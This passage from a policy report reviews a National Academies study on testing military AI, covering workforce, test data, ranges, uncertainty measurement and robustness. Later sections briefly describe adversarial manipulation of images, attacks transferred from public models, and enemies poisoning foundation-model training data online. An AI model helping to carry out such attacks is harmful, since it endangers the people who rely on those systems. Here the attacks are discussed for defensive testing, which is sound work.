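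She may also leave for a technology company, since the department's training will make her more attractive to one. Tracking will not prevent her departure. The department approved a plan in April 2026 that addresses this problem. Its *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* announces an effort to recruit, train and retain AI professionals, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* adds that the plan includes financial incentives and a career track on which experts can advance without becoming managers. The expert track improves on the committee's proposals, which concentrated on where the department should post people and offered less to those who wanted to remain specialists.

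### Recruiting from outside

Finding people like Ortiz would not be enough. The committee admitted that the department could not build an AI test workforce fast enough to meet the demand it expected over the next five years, that is, until 2028. It therefore listed ways of bringing in or promoting people:

| Tool | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for service | The Pentagon pays for a science or engineering degree, and the graduate works for it for one year per year of funding | A student who starts a four-year degree in 2024 graduates in 2028 |
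| Contractors | AI specialists work inside the department's test facilities | Their knowledge leaves with them, and they must not test their own employer's products |
| Accelerated promotion | A 2018 law allows temporary promotions for officers with scarce skills | The Secretary of the Air Force must first declare a critical shortage, and sergeants like Ortiz do not qualify |

Of these options, only contractors could add many testers quickly. GAO described other tools the Air Force already used for civilians, including faster hiring, higher pay and up to $30,000 toward student loans for a three-year commitment. The loan repayment comes to at most $10,000 a year, which may persuade a new graduate but probably not an experienced engineer.

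The Pentagon's civilian workforce also shrank by 10.7 percent, from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That figure covers all civilian jobs, and nobody has published what share of those who left were AI testers. If the Pentagon still cannot fully identify its AI workforce, it may not know the share itself. But the cuts at its operational test office directly affected testers.

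### Changing the test culture

The committee thought new staff would achieve little if their organizations kept working in the same way. It described the Air Force's test culture as unique, elite and highly successful, and expected that to make it hard to change. In Recommendation 4-6, it called for a culture of AI testing that combined the best of the existing culture with more tolerance of risk and quicker adaptation.

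The committee did not set out a method or list which practices to keep. The National Academies summary credits the department's past success to disciplined engineering, steady funding and training throughout a career. These are obvious candidates to keep, as is testers' readiness to stop an unsafe flight. It is easier to infer, from the differences between AI and aircraft, that the department has to drop the strict separation of developmental from operational testing and the expectation that testing ends.

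The committee warned that leaders who rushed the change, without understanding it or explaining the reasons to testers, could irreversibly harm the existing culture and fail to establish a lasting new one. It advised leaders to first work out with testers and outside AI experts what to change, what to preserve and why. The committee also wrote in its summary that "There is no time to waste", but leaders can follow both pieces of advice if they begin training and hiring at once and take longer to change rules and habits. The preference for outside teachers is a more practical difficulty, because testers who hear that the department would rather not rely on retraining them have less reason to support the change.

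The committee believed that culture change begins with leaders, and it wanted them to tell both services immediately that AI testing mattered and that the old culture was worth preserving. Wolfe's message in May 2026 was that the Air Force was going "all in" on AI.

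## Test infrastructure, data and research priorities

Trained testers also need data, computers and simulators, and in 2023 the department was short of all of them. The National Academies committee found that the department collected huge amounts of data but, with few exceptions, did not store them in a form that AI developers and testers could easily use. Recommendations 3-1, 4-5 and 5-2 deal with equipment, data and their protection. Recommendations 5-1 and 6-1 to 6-3 call for research on problems that better equipment alone would not solve.

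### Recording and storing usable data

The National Academies committee wanted aircraft that carry AI to record data from their sensors and controls and send it back in a form ready for training. Engineers need saved winter images, for example, to fix a detector that fails in snow. Program offices would have to include storage space, a data link and a common format in the requirements for the aircraft and its sensors, possibly years before anyone trains the model.

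Under Recommendation 4-5, the department should update its data strategy and treat data as a "first-class citizen", tracking, curating and protecting it instead of keeping whatever is left over. The plan should include metrics and cover computing and storage, wider data collection, simulators, and methods adapted from private industry. Each AI project would also need a data pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw recordings into labeled training and test sets.

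Onboard computers are another obstacle. They differ between aircraft types because each type has its own limits on size, weight, power and security. The committee wanted a few standard modular configurations, which would give vendors a bigger market and testers fewer combinations to check.

### Retraining and retesting in the field

Companies already sell software that monitors, retrains and redeploys models. The committee knew of no product that would suit the department unmodified, largely because many are designed for a constant, fast connection to a commercial cloud, which bases near the fighting often lack. In Recommendation 3-1, the committee asked the AI testing champion to list and rank the department's needs, then work with vendors to adapt their products.

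The link matters because a base can collect images faster than it can send them. For example, if a base has a connection of 10 megabits per second and its aircraft record two terabytes of images in a week (all figures invented), sending that week's images would take more than 18 days.

| What the base sends | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the images | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |
| The 1% on which analysts overruled the detector | 20 gigabytes | 4.4 hours |
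| A retrained model | 200 megabytes | Under 3 minutes |

A base can send a model far more easily than the data used to train it, which favors the committee's proposal to put computers and trained staff in the field to retrain and retest models there. The bases would later send their model updates to a central system, an arrangement known as federated learning.

Updating a model at individual bases carries risks. A base in the snow may have only winter images, so it would need stored test images from other conditions to detect whether the model has become worse in mild weather. If the central system merges updates from several bases, the result is a new model that none of them has tested.

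### Simulators and digital twins

The committee wanted simulators and digital twins to supply some of the conditions missing from recorded data. It pointed to existing projects such as the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon designed for testing fifth-generation aircraft, and a digital copy of the ranges around Eglin. It also wanted "sandboxes", separate environments where testers can study how an AI-enabled weapon fails, alone or combined with other systems.

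A simulator can mislead testers if it contains the same mistakes as the model being tested. A contractor who builds both a detector and its simulator, for example, may make the same wrong assumption about snow in each. As a partial remedy, *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urges the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of the environment and of enemy threats. Common tools would save each program from building its own, but an error in one would affect every program that used it.

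The department has made uneven progress on digital twins. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes "pockets of excellence" but concludes that the work was not on course to produce a unified capability for both services. It attributes this to inconsistent funding and a lack of common leadership, strategy and architecture. Programs often stop maintaining their digital models once the physical system enters service, and manufacturers often keep the models. The T-7A training aircraft was the department's first designed digitally from the start, yet the contract prevented the Air Force from using Boeing's models. Such terms make it very hard for testers to build a reliable twin of an aircraft. The 2025 study recommended standard contract terms on data rights and one senior leader for digital transformation, a role much like that of the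 testing champion.

### Zero-trust security

In a zero-trust network, users, devices and programs must repeatedly prove they are authorized, even when already inside the network. When the National Academies committee wrote its report, the Pentagon was applying its zero-trust strategy only to enterprise systems, the general networks that its organizations share. Recommendation 5-2 would extend the strategy to all of the Pentagon's AI-enabled systems. An engineer allowed to retrain the detector might then not be allowed to change the test images, and an intruder in one part of the network could not easily reach the rest.

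The committee acknowledged that keeping training data apart from operational networks, which makes the data safer, also slows retraining on fresh data from the field. It was too optimistic when it wrote that authenticating sensors and other inputs would largely deal with attacks on deployed systems. An authenticated camera can still send an image of a disguised vehicle, and the same chapter lists camouflage among the ways to attack a system whose cyber defenses are intact.

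### Paying for ranges and equipment

Users pay for their tests at Eglin and other major ranges. This model, which the National Academies report calls "pay to play," suits programs that budget for tests well in advance, but not urgent AI updates. The committee asked leaders to resolve the mismatch and asked the champion to review the response times in contracts, but it proposed no mechanism. One possible solution is a small reserve fund under the champion, which would pay the range at once and recover the money from the program later.

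Range space is also limited. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has called for more and better-connected airspace because modern weapons and threats have outgrown the open-air ranges. In October 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reported that the two services were working together to open their ranges to approved defense firms. AI companies could then test earlier in development, but they would compete for range time.

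The committee expected leaders to substantially underestimate the cost of modernization, so it asked the department for a comprehensive analysis of the resources required. The wording is "initiate" in chapter 4 but "update" in the National Academies summary, so it is unclear whether an analysis already existed. Neither the summary nor chapters 4 to 6 give a total, and the committee probably had no basis for one. It cited a Pentagon study whose main conclusion was that nobody had produced an evidence-based analysis of the gaps between the testing that AI programs need and the equipment available.

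### Shared test software and the Eglin proving ground

The committee recommended that the department use the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of test programs from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), rather than build everything itself. According to *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022), the office asked vendors for prototypes in November 2022, with an emphasis on classifying images and detecting objects.

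CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the tools that resulted. One program alters images to test how well a model performs despite disturbances. Another checks for wrong labels, and a third divides data into training and test sets while keeping subgroups fairly represented. The third would prevent all the winter images from ending up in the training set, but it could not make up for a lack of winter images in the original data. The RAVEN platform serves organizations without their own AI infrastructure.

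Contractors develop much of this software, and some of it is open source. The contractor Kitware's own account, *CDAO JATIC*, mentions a one-year, $2.2 million award to continue work on two toolkits. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, lists JATIC among its AI programs online. JATIC covers part of Recommendation 4-5 at modest cost, but its model-testing software does not provide data recording on aircraft or time on test ranges.

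The committee welcomed Eglin's Autonomy, Data, and AI Experimentation proving ground, which AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, helped set up in 2022. Its staff assess whether commercial technology is suitable for the Air Force and, if so, write a test plan for it. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, and Military Embedded Systems, in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), reported that a separate project at the base had begun testing F-16s that AI agents can fly by July 2026.

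### Six areas of research

Recommendation 6-1 names six areas that might help to detect and reduce AI corruption. The National Academies chapter on emerging technologies explains what each could do for testers:

- Research on trustworthy AI should produce models that report how uncertain they are, so that tests of a complete system can start from known limits.
- Foundation models are very large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Testers could examine the base model thoroughly and do less work on each adaptation.
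- Informed machine learning builds known physics or rules into a model. This can rule out some impossible outputs and reduce the number of cases to test, provided that the same physics applies in use. A model built around one radar may fail on another.
- AI-based data generators could produce test cases that are rare, dangerous or expensive to record.
- AI for games such as StarCraft could lead to systems that plan and make complex decisions. These would be harder to test, but related research on safe control can identify the states that lead to failure and narrow the search for them.
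- Better theory could predict how a model will behave in conditions that nobody can test.

### Generated test data

A data generator estimates how common different kinds of images are in its training data, then generates new images from that estimate. It tends to produce typical examples. The committee warned that a generator can produce realistic-looking images but leave out rare events that are critical to a mission.

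In a hypothetical case, a detector finds every vehicle except those under white camouflage netting, which make up one in 500. A real test set of 10,000 vehicles would include about 20 of them. A synthetic set of the same size might include only two if the generator produces too few rare cases. The detector's score would then rise from 99.8 to 99.98 percent, and every image would look convincing to a person checking the set.

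Testers can use the generator to make 1,000 images of vehicles under netting and score the detector on them separately. But if the generator was trained on only a handful of real examples, it may draw the netting wrongly, and the vehicles may be easier to detect than they would be under real netting. Someone still has to compare the detector's errors on real and generated images of the same condition. In Recommendation 6-3, the committee sensibly asked the department to assess generators for particular applications before relying on them, and in the chapter it also called for standard tests of the generators.

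Rare events matter most where a failure can kill. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts an image classifier that is right 97 percent of the time with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. Testing alone can't show that a system meets that requirement. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a billion trials, testers would need about three billion representative trials without a failure. A data generator could produce that many trials, but it would be hard to show that they were representative. The 2025 study instead advises engineers to add safeguards around the model, such as radar or lidar that works when the camera fails.

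### Measuring uncertainty

A detector that reports its own uncertainty can warn its users when to check its output. The National Academies committee called this essential and singled out conformal inference, also known as conformal prediction, as a promising method. Suppose a model estimates the distance from an aircraft to a vehicle:

1. Testers set aside 99 images with known distances, which the engineers have not used for training, and record the size of the model's error on each.
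2. They sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 12 meters.
3. For a new image, the model estimates 800 meters, and the system reports a range of 788 to 812 meters.

The range will contain the true distance at least 90 percent of the time if the new image and the 99 held-out images all come from the same conditions. The new image's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size. The range contains the true distance whenever the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, and the chance of that is at least 90 in 100. In general, with *n* held-out errors and a desired coverage *c*, testers take the error at position (*n* + 1) × *c*, rounded up.

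The method works with any model, so it is attractive for testing products whose inner workings are secret. The committee's statement that it requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data is true only of the distribution's shape. The new data must still come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

Snow violates that condition. If it doubles every error, the 12-meter margin covers only the images on which the model would have been wrong by 6 meters or less in mild weather. If 60 of the original 99 errors were that small, coverage falls to about 60 percent, while the system still reports the same margin. Testers can restore the guarantee without retraining the model by using 99 winter images, which would give a margin of about 24 meters. But someone must first notice the shift and measure the true distances.

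Even without a shift, the 90 percent is an average. If nine images in ten show clear weather, the range could be right for 94 percent of those and only 54 percent of the foggy ones, and still be right for 90 percent overall. Conformal prediction in this basic form also does not meet the stricter requirement in the 2025 study on safety-critical systems, which is a measure of uncertainty for each individual input that guarantees high accuracy whenever the uncertainty is low.

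### Robustness against performance

Adding manipulated examples to a model's training data can make it more resistant to attack. The National Academies committee found that this often makes the model worse at its ordinary work, and that nobody understood the trade-off well even on standard research datasets. Defenses also tend to work only against the attacks their designers anticipated. In Recommendation 5-1, the committee asked the department to fund research that measures the trade-off under operational conditions, with both known and new attacks. It also called for research into ways to keep systems working under attack, with a person stepping in if necessary.

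In a hypothetical example, an ordinary detector finds 93 percent of vehicles in normal images and 30 percent in manipulated ones, while a hardened version finds 88 and 75 percent. The hardened version finds more vehicles overall only if the enemy manipulates more than 10 percent of images. A commander could use that threshold to choose between them. However, an enemy who learns which version is in use can change the rate of manipulation, and the 75 percent may not hold for a new kind of attack.

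How much of this research the department needs depends partly on Finding 5-1. According to that finding, existing research concerns attacks that require unimpeded access to a model, and these are unlikely to be practical against deployed systems with normal protections. Section 5.8 includes the same judgment, but also a warning that the attacks may still succeed because an attack developed on a more accessible model can carry over to the protected one. According to Chapter 6, some attacks work even when the model's details are hidden.

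The finding is right that good security makes the model itself hard to reach, but that is a poor reason to spend less on robustness, because an enemy may be able to attack the model without access to it. The risk is probably greater if the department adapts a commercial model that its enemies can also study. Red teams should therefore test how well attacks developed on public models work against the department's own.

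### Foundation models since 2023

Recommendation 6-1 presents foundation models as a way to better detect and reduce corruption, but the National Academies chapter says little about how. Most of the benefits it describes concern speed and cost, and it also describes several new risks. An adapted model can inherit the faults of its base, so one weakness may appear in many applications at once. When an adaptation fails, testers may be unable to tell whether the base, the adaptation or the combination is at fault. An enemy could also plant misleading material online for a commercial developer to collect as training data, and the committee considered this almost impossible to detect.

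Sharing one base model saves testing effort but also spreads that model's faults. The committee had good reason to recommend research on foundation models, since the department was likely to use them, but it had not shown that they were a remedy. The 2025 study on safety-critical systems offers a better argument. It reports that language models effectively translate requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications, which could help testers with one of their hardest jobs.

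Other statements from 2023 are out of date. The committee listed "candidate applications for early Air Force adoption", such as translation and summaries of intelligence, and discussed which supercomputers the department might use to train large models. The military now uses commercial models every day. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing.

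US Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude in combat operations, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The department's testers now need a supercomputer for training less than they need information from vendors about models the testers did not build.

According to Finding 6-3, language models that handle several kinds of data were "just recently becoming available", but they are now ordinary commercial products. Finding 6-2, that no metrics existed for how large models affect the tasks people use them for, is only partly out of date. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a workshop report from the University of Pennsylvania, notes that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and that its meaning depends on context.

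The government has since launched an effort called Mystic Depot, which asks industry for systems that can test newly released models on military tasks. ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks should break each mission into measurable tasks with clear scoring, and that the system should test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone.
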